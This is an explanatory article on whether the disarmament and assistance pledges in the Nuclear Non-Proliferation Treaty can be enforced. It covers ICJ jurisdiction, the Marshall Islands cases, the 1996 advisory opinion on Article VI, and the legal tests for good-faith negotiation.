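# Legal enforceability of reciprocal pledges in unequal arms control treaties

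## The nuclear bargain and the meaning of an enforceable promise

Most of the world's states have renounced nuclear weapons under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) had already tested nuclear weapons, and the treaty sets no deadline for giving up those weapons. The other parties may not acquire any. In return, they received promises of help with civilian nuclear energy and of negotiations towards nuclear disarmament.

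A non-nuclear state that has kept its side of the bargain for decades, and believes that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept theirs, may have no court to hear its complaint. A company can sue over a broken contract, but a state can take another state to an international court only if that other state has agreed to it, and the NPT contains no such agreement. States that accepted limits on artificial intelligence in exchange for a promise from the leading AI states would face the same problem.

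### What each class of party owes

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), limits the privileged class of nuclear-weapon states to those that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (Article IX). A state that first tested later, as India did in 1974, could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Article I forbids the five to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or to help a non-nuclear state make them. Article II forbids the non-nuclear states to receive, make or otherwise acquire them. To verify compliance with Article II, Article III requires each non-nuclear state to conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use. The agreement must cover all such material on the state's territory or under its control.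 A state that joins late must open negotiations with the Agency by the day it deposits its ratification, and the agreement must enter into force within eighteen months after they begin. Article III requires nothing comparable of the five, although all of them have since voluntarily let the Agency inspect some civilian sites.

The promises made in return are looser. Article IV confirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges all parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help others to develop nuclear energy, with due consideration for the needs of developing regions. The article does not specify how much help they must give or who judges what is possible.

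Article VI holds the disarmament promise. Each party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, and also on a treaty on general and complete disarmament. The duty falls on all parties, though only five of them have arsenals that the treaty tolerates. It comes with no deadline, no number of warheads and no named forum. (The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the duty extends to reaching disarmament as well as talking about it.)

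The drafters could define the obligations of the five nuclear-weapon states precisely when they wanted to. Article V promised non-nuclear states the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, for uses such as digging canals, at a charge that excluded research and development costs. A tribunal could have checked an invoice against that term, but no occasion arose because states later abandoned peaceful explosions.

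Any party may propose an amendment to the treaty under Article VIII, but adopting it requires a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then sitting on the IAEA's Board of Governors. Article X lets any party leave at three months' notice if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, though it must state those events in its notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. Article X also set an initial term of twenty-five years, which the parties extended indefinitely in 1995.

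Here, an "unequal treaty" means one that gives one class of parties rights or weapons it denies to the others. Historians also use the phrase for treaties that a stronger power imposed by force, such as the Treaty of Nanking of 1842, by which Britain took Hong Kong from China after the First Opium War. Modern treaty law treats an agreement extracted by the unlawful threat or use of force as void, but an agreement that states freely entered is valid however lopsided its terms. The reciprocal pledge is what the privileged parties promise in return for the others' restraint, and Article VI is the leading example.

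### Binding, justiciable, enforceable

Asking whether a pledge is "legally enforceable" raises several questions at once. A pledge is binding if it creates a legal duty, even if no court can hear a claim about it. It is justiciable if a court or tribunal has jurisdiction over the claim and a legal standard for deciding it. It is enforceable if there is some means, judicial or not, of imposing consequences for a breach.

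Article VI binds the United States, which ratified the treaty, but the duty is not justiciable. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, a small Pacific state where the United States tested nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, tried to enforce that duty before the International Court of Justice (ICJ). According to the ICJ's judgment in *Obligations concerning Negotiations relating to Cessation of the Nuclear Arms Race* (2016), it filed nine applications, one against each state that it believed to possess nuclear weapons. Only the applications against India, Pakistan and the United Kingdom went onto the Court's list, because those three states had accepted its jurisdiction in advance. The Court dismissed all three cases in 2016 on a preliminary point. The Marshall Islands invited the other six states, including the United States, to accept jurisdiction for their cases, but none did. The American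 duty remains binding, though no judge has examined it.

The usual example of a claim that a court could decide but nobody could enforce is Nicaragua's case against the United States. In 1986 the ICJ held that American support for the contra rebels and the mining of Nicaraguan waters had broken international law, and that the United States owed reparation. The *Handbook on accepting the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* (2014), which the Swiss foreign ministry (FDFA) wrote with six other governments, explains that under the UN Charter, if a state ignores a judgment, the other party may turn to the Security Council. Nicaragua did so, and the United States vetoed the resolution. Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991 without having received compensation.

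That outcome is not typical. According to the handbook, states usually make every effort to comply with the Court's judgments. But it shows what a permanent member of the Security Council can do, and all five NPT nuclear-weapon states are permanent members. Radio Algérie's *Guterres Emphasizes the Mandatory Respect for the Rulings* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres insisted in April 2026 that respect for the Court's rulings is mandatory under the Charter. He was restating that judgments are binding, which is a separate issue from who will impose consequences on a veto-holding state that disregards one.

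A respondent can also argue that weak enforcement is a reason not to hear the case. One of the United Kingdom's five preliminary objections to the Marshall Islands' claim was that the Court should decline jurisdiction because a judgment would have no practical consequence. The Court upheld a different objection and never ruled on this one.

Enforcement also does not depend on a court. In 2006 the IAEA's Board of Governors had Iran's nuclear programme reported to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions by the end of that year without any court ruling. A state can therefore be penalised for breaking a promise that is not justiciable, which is roughly the position of the non-nuclear states under the NPT.

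### How a case reaches the International Court of Justice

The ICJ is the UN's principal judicial organ, with fifteen judges in The Hague. All 193 UN members are parties to its Statute, which gives them access to the Court but does not oblige them to appear. Both sides must consent to a contentious case, which is a case between states that ends in a binding judgment. States can give that consent in four ways.

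A state may consent in advance and in general by making an optional clause declaration under Article 36(2) of the Statute, accepting the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice* counts 73 states with declarations in force, and a United Nations budget document counts 74. A United Nations notice under the same title (2026) adds Iceland, which made its declaration in February 2026. States may attach reservations that exclude certain kinds of dispute, but the Swiss FDFA's handbook points out that opponents will invoke a state's reservation against it when it brings a case of its own.

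Only the United Kingdom, of the five NPT nuclear-weapon states, has a declaration in force. The Treaty Collection marks those of France and the United States as ended and does not list China or Russia. France withdrew in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over atmospheric nuclear tests, and the United States gave notice in 1985, while Nicaragua's case against it was under way.

After the Marshall Islands sued it, the United Kingdom kept its declaration accepting the International Court of Justice's compulsory jurisdiction but changed the terms. The new declaration of 22 February 2017, published in the Court's *United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (2017), excludes any dispute connected with nuclear disarmament or nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states have also consented to jurisdiction and take part in the case. *UK revokes ICJ jurisdiction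 over its nuclear weapons*, from the London nuclear policy think tank BASIC, reported that Sir Alan Duncan, then a Foreign Office minister, announced the change in a statement that discussed the Marshall Islands judgment. In *The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter*, the British government's legal adviser, Sally Langrish, has since cited acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction as proof of her country's support for the Court, although that acceptance is subject to the nuclear exclusion. A non-nuclear state with a complaint about Article VI cannot now use the optional clause to sue any of the five unless all five agree.

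A state can also consent to jurisdiction through a treaty's compromissory clause, which sends disputes about the treaty to a named court or tribunal. More than 300 treaties confer jurisdiction on the ICJ. By the handbook's count, about 40% of the Court's cases up to 2014 came through a treaty and about 30% through optional clause declarations. Under the handbook's model clause, any party to a dispute over the treaty's interpretation or application may refer the dispute to the Court once negotiation has failed. An optional paragraph lets a state refuse the clause when it joins the treaty.

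A clause of this kind can give the ICJ jurisdiction over states that do not otherwise accept it. Israel ended its optional clause declaration in the 1980s, but South Africa could still file a case against it in 2023 because both are parties to the Genocide Convention, and Article IX of that convention sends disputes to the court.

The NPT has no compromissory clause. None of its eleven articles mentions a court, an arbitrator or any other procedure for settling disputes between parties. Adding such a clause would require an amendment, which any of the five nuclear-weapon states can block under Article VIII.

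Two states already in a dispute may instead sign a special agreement that defines the dispute and submits it to the Court. Any nuclear-weapon state could sign such an agreement over Article VI, but none has.

The remaining option is to file first and seek consent afterwards. Under Article 38(5) of the Rules of Court, an application against a state that has not consented is sent to that state's government, but the case goes no further unless the government agrees. The Marshall Islands took this approach with the six states that had no usable declarations. Mali tried the same against Algeria in 2025, and the NUS Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin* (2025) notes that no proceedings will follow until Algeria consents. Governments do sometimes consent, as France did in April 2003 when the Republic of the Congo filed an application over criminal proceedings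 in France. According to the International Court of Justice, this was the first consent under Article 38(5), 25 years after the Court adopted its current Rules. The International Court of Justice (2019) leaves applications that never obtain consent out of its statistics, so its figures do not show how often states try and fail.

The Court can also give advisory opinions, which do not require any state's consent to jurisdiction. The General Assembly, the Security Council or another authorised UN body must submit the legal question. A single state cannot, though it can lobby for a majority in the Assembly. The opinion has authority but binds no state. In December 1994 the Assembly asked whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons, and the Court's reply of July 1996 included its reading of Article VI. The following year, a member of parliament asked the British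 government whether it accepted the opinion as a basis for policy. The minister's reply is recorded in Hansard's *HC Deb 22 May 1997 vol 294 cc135-6W* (1997). He welcomed the Court's recognition of the nuclear-weapon states' obligation on disarmament but said the opinion did not require any change in Britain's deterrence policy.

### How each side's duty is policed

Neither side of the NPT bargain has a court behind it, but the non-nuclear side has a good deal else.

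| | Non-nuclear states: not to acquire weapons (Articles II and III) | Nuclear-weapon states: to negotiate disarmament (Article VI) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gathers the facts | IAEA inspectors, under a safeguards agreement | Nobody with a mandate to inspect |
| Who can find a breach | The IAEA's Board of Governors | In practice nobody; a review conference discusses the record every five years |
| What can follow | Report to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions | A final document, if every party agrees to one |
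| Court named in the treaty | None | None |

The left-hand column draws on the IAEA Statute as well as the NPT. Under Article XII of the Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board, and the Board must report any non-compliance it finds to the Security Council. The five nuclear-weapon states hold vetoes on the Council and so help decide what happens to a non-nuclear state in breach, but no comparable body decides what happens if they breach their own obligations.

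The disarmament pledge in Article VI is harder to verify than the non-nuclear states' pledge not to build weapons, partly because inspectors can weigh uranium and compare the result with a ledger but have no way to measure good faith in negotiations. But the drafters also chose to word Article VI vaguely. A promise to cut to a stated number of warheads by a stated year would have given inspectors something to count.

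The review conference is a weak remedy even under the treaty's own terms. Article VIII guaranteed only one, five years after the treaty entered into force, and left later ones to the request of a majority. The five-yearly cycle became settled practice, and the parties strengthened it in 1995 and 2000, as the United Nations' *The Eighth Review Conference of the Parties to the Treaty* (2010) recalls. But the conferences work by consensus, so a state accused of breaking its promise can block any text that records the breach.

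The 2026 conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), successive drafts dropped language on the urgency of disarmament, criticism of states that modernise and expand their arsenals, and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not entitle anyone to possess the weapons indefinitely. The passages on Iran's breaches of its safeguards duties shrank to one disputed paragraph. The United States blamed Iran for the failure, and Iran accused the United States, the United Kingdom and France of a "manifest violation" of their own obligations. The conference could uphold neither charge. The IAEA and the Security Council could still take up Iran's safeguards record, but the treaty provided no other forum for the complaint about disarmament.

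Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, told reporters afterwards that the treaty's legal obligations remained, and that the nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that others would keep honouring theirs regardless. The parties next meet to review the treaty in 2031.

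## What the 1996 advisory opinion said about disarmament

The ICJ has interpreted Article VI only once, in an advisory opinion of 8 July 1996, and the General Assembly had not asked it to. *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) records that the question in resolution 49/75 K concerned only the threat or use of nuclear weapons. In the resolution's preamble, however, the Assembly complained of slow progress on disarmament and described the complete elimination of nuclear weapons as the only guarantee against nuclear war.

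The Assembly adopted the request by 78 votes to 43, with 38 abstentions, as Judge Shigeru Oda of Japan pointed out in his dissent (International Court of Justice, 1996). He thought the sponsors wanted to promote the abolition of nuclear weapons and had little interest in learning what the law was. In his separate opinion, Judge Guillaume of France (1996) traced the request to the World Court Project, a campaign that an association of anti-nuclear lawyers and its allies launched in 1992. He wondered whether the Court should have dismissed the request for that reason, but no state had raised the objection.

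Twenty-eight states filed written statements, including the Marshall Islands and every NPT nuclear-weapon state except China. The Court rejected the argument that the question was too political to answer and voted thirteen to one to give an opinion, with Judge Oda voting against.

### From the use of weapons to their abolition

The Court concluded that threatening or using nuclear weapons would "generally" break the law of armed conflict. However, it could not decide whether a state might lawfully do so in extreme self-defence, when its survival was at stake.

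Paragraph 98 of the opinion connects that gap to disarmament. The International Court of Justice said that continuing disagreement over the legal status of weapons as deadly as nuclear weapons was bound to harm international law and the stability of the international order. It thought the best way to end the disagreement was "long-promised" complete nuclear disarmament. The Court therefore treated disarmament as a further aspect of the question, "seen in a broader context".

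The Court then quoted Article VI and interpreted it in one sentence of paragraph 99. It held that the article imposes a duty to "achieve a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by negotiating in good faith. This duty goes beyond a "mere obligation of conduct", which requires only a certain effort.

Paragraph 100 deals with who owes this duty. The Court said that the duty "formally" concerned the 182 states then party to the NPT. It added that virtually the whole international community appeared to have taken part when the General Assembly unanimously adopted resolutions on nuclear disarmament. Its two examples were the Assembly's first resolution, of January 1946, which set up a commission to propose ways of removing atomic weapons from national arsenals, and Resolution 808 A (IX), of November 1954, which called for a draft convention banning the use and manufacture of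 nuclear weapons.

In paragraph 102 the Court discussed good faith. It cited the UN Charter and Article 26 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which requires parties to perform their treaties in good faith. It also quoted its 1974 judgment in Australia's case against France over nuclear tests, in which it had linked good faith to the trust that states need to cooperate. The Court did not explain how a judge would recognise bad faith in disarmament talks, and it accused no state of it.

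As its last piece of support, the Court cited Security Council resolution 984 in paragraph 103. The Council adopted the resolution in April 1995, shortly before the NPT's parties extended the treaty indefinitely, and urged "all States" to pursue the negotiations Article VI provides for. The Court noted that the 1995 conference had also reaffirmed the importance of the obligation, and called disarmament an objective of vital importance to the whole international community.

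The Court stated its formal conclusion on disarmament in paragraph 105(2)F (2F). The wording of 2F differs from both Article VI and the Court's reasoning leading up to 2F.

| Text | What states must do | Which states |
|---|---|---|
| NPT, Article VI | "Pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures relating to nuclear disarmament | Each party |
| Opinion, paragraph 99 | Achieve nuclear disarmament through good-faith negotiations | Each party, since the Court is interpreting Article VI |
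| Opinion, paragraph 100 | Pursue negotiations and conclude them | "Formally", the 182 parties |
| Opinion, paragraph 105(2)F | Pursue negotiations leading to nuclear disarmament and bring them to a conclusion | None specified |

### The votes

All fourteen judges voted for paragraph 2F, including nationals of all five NPT nuclear-weapon states and Oda, who believed the Court should have declined to give any opinion.

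The conclusion on use, paragraph 105(2)E, split the judges seven to seven. One seat on the Court was vacant, so President Mohammed Bedjaoui of Algeria decided it with his casting vote. The tie makes the judges look more divided than they were, because a single vote covered two statements: that threat or use would generally be unlawful, and that the Court could not decide the extreme case. IPPNW (2023), an international federation of physicians that had campaigned for the request, objected that the single vote obscured the judges' real positions. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory Opinion of the International Court of Justice on Nuclear Weapons* (2026) counts ten judges to four in favour of general illegality, because three of the seven dissenters objected only to the possible exception. The count comes from a campaigner, but the dissenting judges' opinions broadly support it.

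The judges voted unanimously for 2F, the paragraph on disarmament. As *Nuclear Weapons, International Law and the World Court* observes, every judge also wrote individually, and those who discussed 2F disagreed about what they had voted for.

The most ambitious reading of the paragraph comes from John Burroughs, senior analyst at the Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy, which helped lead the World Court Project. In *Remarks of John Burroughs* (2026), he argued that the duty binds all states and requires them to achieve nuclear disarmament as well as pursue it, whether or not they achieve general disarmament.

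### A duty to reach a result

The difference between obligations of conduct and obligations of result matters to anyone considering going to court. A lawyer who works diligently meets an obligation of conduct even if the case is lost, but a builder who never finishes the house breaches an obligation of result, however diligent the work.

Paragraph 99 explicitly supports the stricter reading, and 2F partly repeats it by requiring states to bring negotiations to a conclusion. *Declaration of President Bedjaoui* (Bedjaoui, 1996) describes a twofold duty to negotiate in good faith and to achieve the desired result. Burroughs, who defends the Court's finding, adds an argument from the structure of the NPT, which he describes as a vehicle for stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, ending the arms race and then negotiating the weapons away. He accepts that a duty to negotiate does not ordinarily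 include a duty to reach agreement, so the Court was treating Article VI as exceptional. He also thinks the need to prevent a nuclear catastrophe influenced the finding.

The main objection to the Court's reading is that the text of Article VI requires the parties to "pursue" negotiations on measures "relating to" disarmament. The Court concluded that they must achieve a precise result, but did not discuss in these paragraphs the treaty's drafting history or how the parties had applied the article since 1970. Guillaume was glad to see Article VI in the Court's reasoning, but wrote that the summary of the parties' obligations in paragraph 2F was unclear.

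Vice-President Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, was more dismissive. He wrote in his dissent that if 2F applied only to parties to the NPT, it was an "anodyne asseveration of the obvious" (International Court of Justice, 1996). He may have accepted that the parties owe a result, or thought that the Court had merely restated Article VI. He did not comment on the words "precise result", so his vote is weak evidence for either reading.

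The Court also described the required result in two ways. In paragraph 99 it is disarmament, but in paragraph 100 and in 2F it is the conclusion of negotiations, which could leave years of dismantling still to do. No state can achieve either result alone. The Court did not consider whether a government that negotiated honestly while its rivals refused would be in breach. It also set no deadline, so a government can always reply that the result is still to come. A claimant would probably do better to complain about conduct, because a judge can examine what a single state did or refused to do.

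### A duty that does not wait for general disarmament

Article VI mentions nuclear disarmament and "general and complete disarmament" in the same sentence. The second phrase also covers conventional forces, and in UN usage it means reducing them to what states need for internal order and UN peacekeeping. If nuclear disarmament had to come after those reductions, the nuclear-weapon states could postpone it almost indefinitely.

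The wording of paragraph 2F suggests that nuclear disarmament does not have to wait for general disarmament. The paragraph does not mention general disarmament, and it applies the phrase "strict and effective international control" to nuclear disarmament, whereas Article VI uses it to describe the treaty on general disarmament. Earlier in the opinion, the Court noted that states had so far outlawed weapons of mass destruction by specific treaties. Burroughs relies on that passage and on the conventions on biological weapons (1972) and chemical weapons (1993), which states concluded without waiting for general disarmament.

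The Court never said, however, that nuclear disarmament and general disarmament were legally independent goals. In paragraph 100 it referred to the search for "general and complete disarmament, especially nuclear disarmament", as though the nuclear goal were part of the general one. The General Assembly had used similar language on the day it requested the opinion. Its resolution 49/75 H, quoted in Oda's dissent, called for efforts to eliminate nuclear weapons "in the framework of general and complete disarmament" and passed by 163 votes to none, with 8 abstentions.

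*And now, abolition*, a text on the website of the British anti-nuclear campaign Trident Ploughshares, says that Schwebel's questions during the hearings sought to link nuclear disarmament to general and complete disarmament, but that he apparently abandoned the idea. His comments on 2F do not mention it. According to Burroughs, Russia still made the link at the 2026 review conference, saying that work towards a nuclear-weapon-free world must be integrated into the framework of general and complete disarmament. Burroughs regards this as close to a denial of the Court's position.

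The case for treating nuclear disarmament separately from general disarmament seems stronger. Article VI lists nuclear disarmament and a treaty on general disarmament as separate subjects of negotiation, and it does not make progress on one a condition of progress on the other. A shared "framework" is a much looser connection than a condition. Burroughs concedes that abolition would probably require limits on missile defences and some non-nuclear missiles. A nuclear-weapon state could therefore raise those subjects in negotiations, but on this reading it could not cite them as a legal reason for refusing to negotiate.

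### Whether the duty binds states outside the NPT

A treaty binds only its parties, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The duty in Article VI could bind such states only if it also existed in customary international law, the unwritten law that arises when states generally follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Lawyers call that belief *opinio juris*.

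Paragraph 2F states that an obligation exists and does not limit it to the parties. The Court's references to unanimous Assembly resolutions and to the Council's appeal to "all States" also suggest a broader obligation, since neither was needed to interpret a treaty for its own members. Several judges read the paragraph broadly. *Separate Opinion of Judge Fleischhauer* (1996) supports it as a "general obligation of States", and *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* says that the Court's opinion reminded "all nations" of their duty to bring the negotiations to a conclusion. Burroughs argues that a close reading "virtually compels the conclusion" that the duty is universal, though he acknowledges that the Court did not expressly say so.

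Bedjaoui thought that the duty to negotiate disarmament and achieve it had become customary law after fifty years of at least formal unanimity, and that it was opposable *erga omnes*, that is, to every state. But Bedjaoui, who presided over the case as the Court's President, presented this as a step beyond what the Court had acknowledged, so the opinion probably does not establish the point by itself.

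In his dissent, Schwebel called the extension of the disarmament duty to states outside the NPT "dubious". He wrote that nobody had argued for it during the proceedings, so the Court had neither heard arguments against it nor shown any authority for it. Guillaume complained that the Court generally gave too much weight to General Assembly resolutions and too little to what states did and believed to be law. When discussing the use of nuclear weapons, he also recalled the Court's ruling in the Nicaragua case that no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted it. Applied to disarmament, that principle would require proof that India or Israel had accepted the duty.

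Resolution 984 is ambiguous on this point. It urged "all States" to negotiate "as provided for in Article VI", but Article VI applies only to the treaty's parties.

The voting records printed in Oda's dissent show that governments endorsed disarmament in some form, but not that they thought the law already obliged them to negotiate it. In December 1995, 154 states voted for resolution 50/70 C, which called for systematic efforts by the nuclear-weapon states towards the ultimate elimination of their weapons. No state opposed it, but India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. On the same day, India, North Korea and Pakistan co-sponsored resolution 50/70 P, which proposed eliminating the weapons within a fixed period, so their abstentions did not signal opposition to abolition. France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against that resolution.

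The Marshall Islands needed the customary law argument for its cases against India and Pakistan, but the Court dismissed those cases without settling the question. Judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade returned to it in his dissent in the case against the United Kingdom. The contents list published by the International Court of Justice (2016) shows that he examined, under the heading of *opinio juris*, two decades of Assembly resolutions following up the 1996 opinion. The majority neither adopted nor rejected his approach.

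### An answer to a question that nobody asked

Some judges who voted for 2F thought it did not belong in the opinion. Guillaume feared that the Court had ruled *ultra petita*, beyond what the request asked, and would have confined the subject to the reasoning. Fleischhauer supported the paragraph because he saw arms reductions and better collective security as the only long-term solution, but he admitted that it went "strictly speaking, beyond the question". Schwebel concluded that lawyers should treat it as dictum, a remark that was unnecessary to the Court's answer and therefore carries less authority.

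Bedjaoui replied that disarmament was too closely connected with the legality of the weapons for the complaint to hold. He added that the idea of ruling *ultra petita*, or beyond what was asked, is alien to the advisory procedure anyway. He has a point about procedure. In a contentious case, judges may decide only the parties' claims, because the parties consented to a ruling on nothing else. An advisory request has no parties to protect in this way.

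That reply doesn't answer Schwebel's criticism, which concerns how well the Court tested the proposition. Governments had prepared their arguments on the threat and use of nuclear weapons. A later court can more easily reconsider a finding that judges reached without full argument, especially one about the supposed duty of states outside the NPT, which nobody had argued for.

Like any advisory opinion, this one bound no state. The United Nations' *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), a summary of the opinion and of the judges' individual texts, restates the Court's position that advisory proceedings give legal advice to the body that asks and do not directly settle disputes between states. Ray Burke, a member of the Irish parliament, seemed to expect more when he asked in November 1996 what Ireland had done, as holder of the EU presidency, to "enforce" the Court's findings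 (Dáil Éireann, *Hague International Court of Justice Declaration*, 1996). A state cannot seek to enforce an advisory opinion as it can a judgment.

The opinion still has some force, because Article VI binds the NPT's parties whatever the Court says, and the opinion is the most authoritative statement of what the article means. A government that rejects the "precise result" reading breaches no duty to the Court, but it has to explain why the Court was wrong. The opinion would not bind a later court either, although judges rarely depart from their predecessors' reading of a treaty without giving reasons.

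### The Assembly's follow-up and the thirtieth anniversary

In resolution 51/45 M of December 1996, the General Assembly underlined the Court's unanimous conclusion on disarmament and called on all states to begin multilateral negotiations in 1997 on a convention to prohibit and eliminate nuclear weapons. No such negotiations began that year. The Assembly has adopted a follow-up resolution every year since. India and Pakistan have generally voted for it, while France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have generally voted against.

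These resolutions are recommendations and cannot turn the Court's advice into a binding order. They may help to show what states believe the law to be, but the votes are hard to interpret. The states that most often oppose the resolutions are already bound by Article VI of the NPT, so they may be voting no because they dislike the proposed convention, without denying the underlying duty. India's support is better evidence for the customary argument, since no treaty obliges it to negotiate, and it would be stronger still if India had said that it was voting out of legal obligation. Schwebel was sceptical of such evidence in general. According to the United Nations summary of his dissent, he argued that repeating earlier resolutions condemning the use of nuclear weapons, in the face of significant opposition, was a sign of ineffectuality.

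By the opinion's thirtieth anniversary in July 2026, its supporters were presenting it as part of a wider body of law. At a conference in The Hague, Burroughs compared it with the Court's 2025 opinion on climate change, which relied on duties to prevent harm and to cooperate. He suggested that a similar concern with preventing harm, to civilian populations and civilisation as well as the environment, lay behind the 1996 passage on disarmament. This is his interpretation; the 1996 Court based paragraphs 99 to 103 on Article VI, good faith and the resolutions, and did not expressly mention a duty to cooperate.

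In the anniversary article on the Peace and Health Blog, a participant in the original campaign goes further, arguing that the Court's finding that no comprehensive prohibition existed, together with the duty to negotiate, led to the Assembly's 2016 decision to open talks on a ban. States adopted the resulting Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in July 2017, and it entered into force in January 2021. The opinion gave supporters of a ban a legal argument, but the Assembly's decision came twenty years later, and conferences in 2013 and 2014 on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons built much of the political support for it. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty.

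## What counts as breaking a promise to negotiate

States that promise to negotiate (a *pactum de negotiando*) must try in good faith to reach an agreement, while states that promise to conclude an agreement (a *pactum de contrahendo*) must actually reach one, usually on terms largely settled beforehand.

Under Article III of the NPT, safeguards agreements must be in force by a deadline, and the IAEA has had a standard text for them since the early 1970s. The disarmament negotiations under Article VI have no deadline or standard text.

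Anyone can check whether a promised agreement exists, but its absence doesn't show which party broke a promise to conclude it. If five rivals fail to produce a disarmament treaty, at least one of them did not agree. To decide which, a judge would have to say what terms each should have accepted, such as how many warheads one state should give up in return for limits on another's missile defences. With a promise to negotiate, the judge can instead check the diplomatic record for who proposed talks, who replied, how long the reply took and whether anyone was willing to compromise.

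### The tests that courts apply

The ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, set the basic standard in a 1931 advisory opinion about a closed railway between Lithuania and Poland. The two governments had accepted a League of Nations recommendation to negotiate. The Court advised that they had to pursue the talks as far as possible, with a view to concluding agreements, but did not have to reach one. Lithuania was therefore not obliged to reopen the railway.

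An arbitral tribunal gave more detail in 1957, in a dispute between France and Spain over Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees. France wanted to divert water from the lake to a power station and return the same volume to the river before it reached Spanish farmers. Spain argued that France needed its consent. The tribunal disagreed, because requiring consent would have given Spain a veto, but it held that France had to consult in good faith and take Spanish interests into account. It gave examples of conduct that would break such a duty, none of which France had engaged in: breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delays, disregarding agreed procedures, and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests.

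The best-known test comes from the *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), in which West Germany disputed its share of the seabed with Denmark and the Netherlands. The ICJ told the three states to negotiate a boundary and to conduct themselves so that the negotiations were "meaningful". It said negotiations are not meaningful when a state "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification of it" (quoted in Trans-Lex, an online collection of legal principles).

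Courts rarely find that a state has failed these tests. In 1969 the ICJ said that the earlier talks over the seabed had not met its standard, but it told the three states to negotiate afresh and did not declare any of them in breach. In 2011, in North Macedonia's case against Greece, it rejected Greece's claim that its neighbour had negotiated in bad faith. A government can hold a hard line for years without breaking the law, as long as it listens to proposals and is capable of changing its mind. Outsiders find it difficult to prove that a government has not met those conditions.

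In *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean (Bolivia v. Chile)* (2018), the International Court of Justice had to decide whether Chile had any duty to negotiate. Bolivia had lost its coast to Chile in a war that began in 1879, and Chilean governments had repeatedly discussed restoring its access to the sea. According to the law firm Fietta, Bolivia relied mainly on bilateral agreements, declarations and unilateral acts by Chile, and also on principles such as acquiescence, estoppel and legitimate expectations. The court found that none of these obliged Chile to negotiate sovereign access. The vote was twelve to three, according to the Blog of the European Journal of International Law.

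The Court reasoned that states may start and end negotiations as they please unless they have agreed to be bound. The words they used, the subject and the conditions of the talks must show that they intended a legal commitment, and a stated willingness to talk does not show this. Judges can disagree about whether states intended to be bound. In *Dissenting opinion of Judge Robinson*, Patrick Robinson of Jamaica concluded that a Chilean memorandum and Bolivia's response to it amounted to a treaty, as did declarations that the two countries made in 1975 and 1977.

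Article VI passes this test easily, because each party has ratified a treaty in which it "undertakes" to pursue negotiations. Later promises are less clearly binding. At the 2000 review conference, the nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, in a final document that every party accepted but none ratified. A claimant would do better to cite this undertaking as evidence of what Article VI means than to sue on it as a separate obligation.

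In its 2018 judgment, the Court repeated that a duty to negotiate does not normally imply a duty to reach agreement. It said that states can agree to more, however, and gave Article VI of the NPT as its example of a duty to achieve a "precise result". This reaffirmed its 1996 reading of Article VI in a binding judgment. The judgment adds only modest support for that reading, because neither Bolivia nor Chile was arguing about nuclear weapons and the Court gave no new reasons.

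### How Article VI came to say "pursue negotiations"

The United States submitted its first draft of a non-proliferation treaty in August 1965, and the Soviet Union followed in September. Neither draft contained an article on disarmament. That November, the General Assembly called for a treaty with an "acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. But when the two countries submitted identical texts to the disarmament committee in Geneva in August 1967, disarmament still appeared only in the preamble.

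Non-nuclear states on the committee wanted the disarmament pledge among the binding articles. In September 1967, Mexico proposed that the nuclear-weapon states should pursue negotiations in good faith, "with all speed and perseverance", on further agreements to ban all nuclear tests, stop manufacturing nuclear weapons, liquidate stockpiles, and remove the weapons and their means of delivery from national arsenals. Romania wanted the nuclear powers to commit to adopting specific measures, which would have gone further than negotiating. Brazil proposed a duty to negotiate a treaty that would end the arms race and eventually eliminate the arsenals.

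The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to include an article on disarmament negotiations in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but not a list of specific measures to negotiate. Their drafts of January 1968 required each party to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures regarding the end of the nuclear arms race and disarmament. Sweden then had the words "at an early date" added to the commitment on ending the arms race, and "nuclear" added before "disarmament".

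Mexico's proposal already used the verb "pursue", so the compromise was mainly about what the negotiations had to cover. The test ban and the halt in manufacture were removed from the operative text, and the duty was placed on all parties instead of only the nuclear-weapon states. The preamble still mentions ending manufacture, liquidating stockpiles and eliminating the weapons from national arsenals, but as goals that easing international tension should help achieve.

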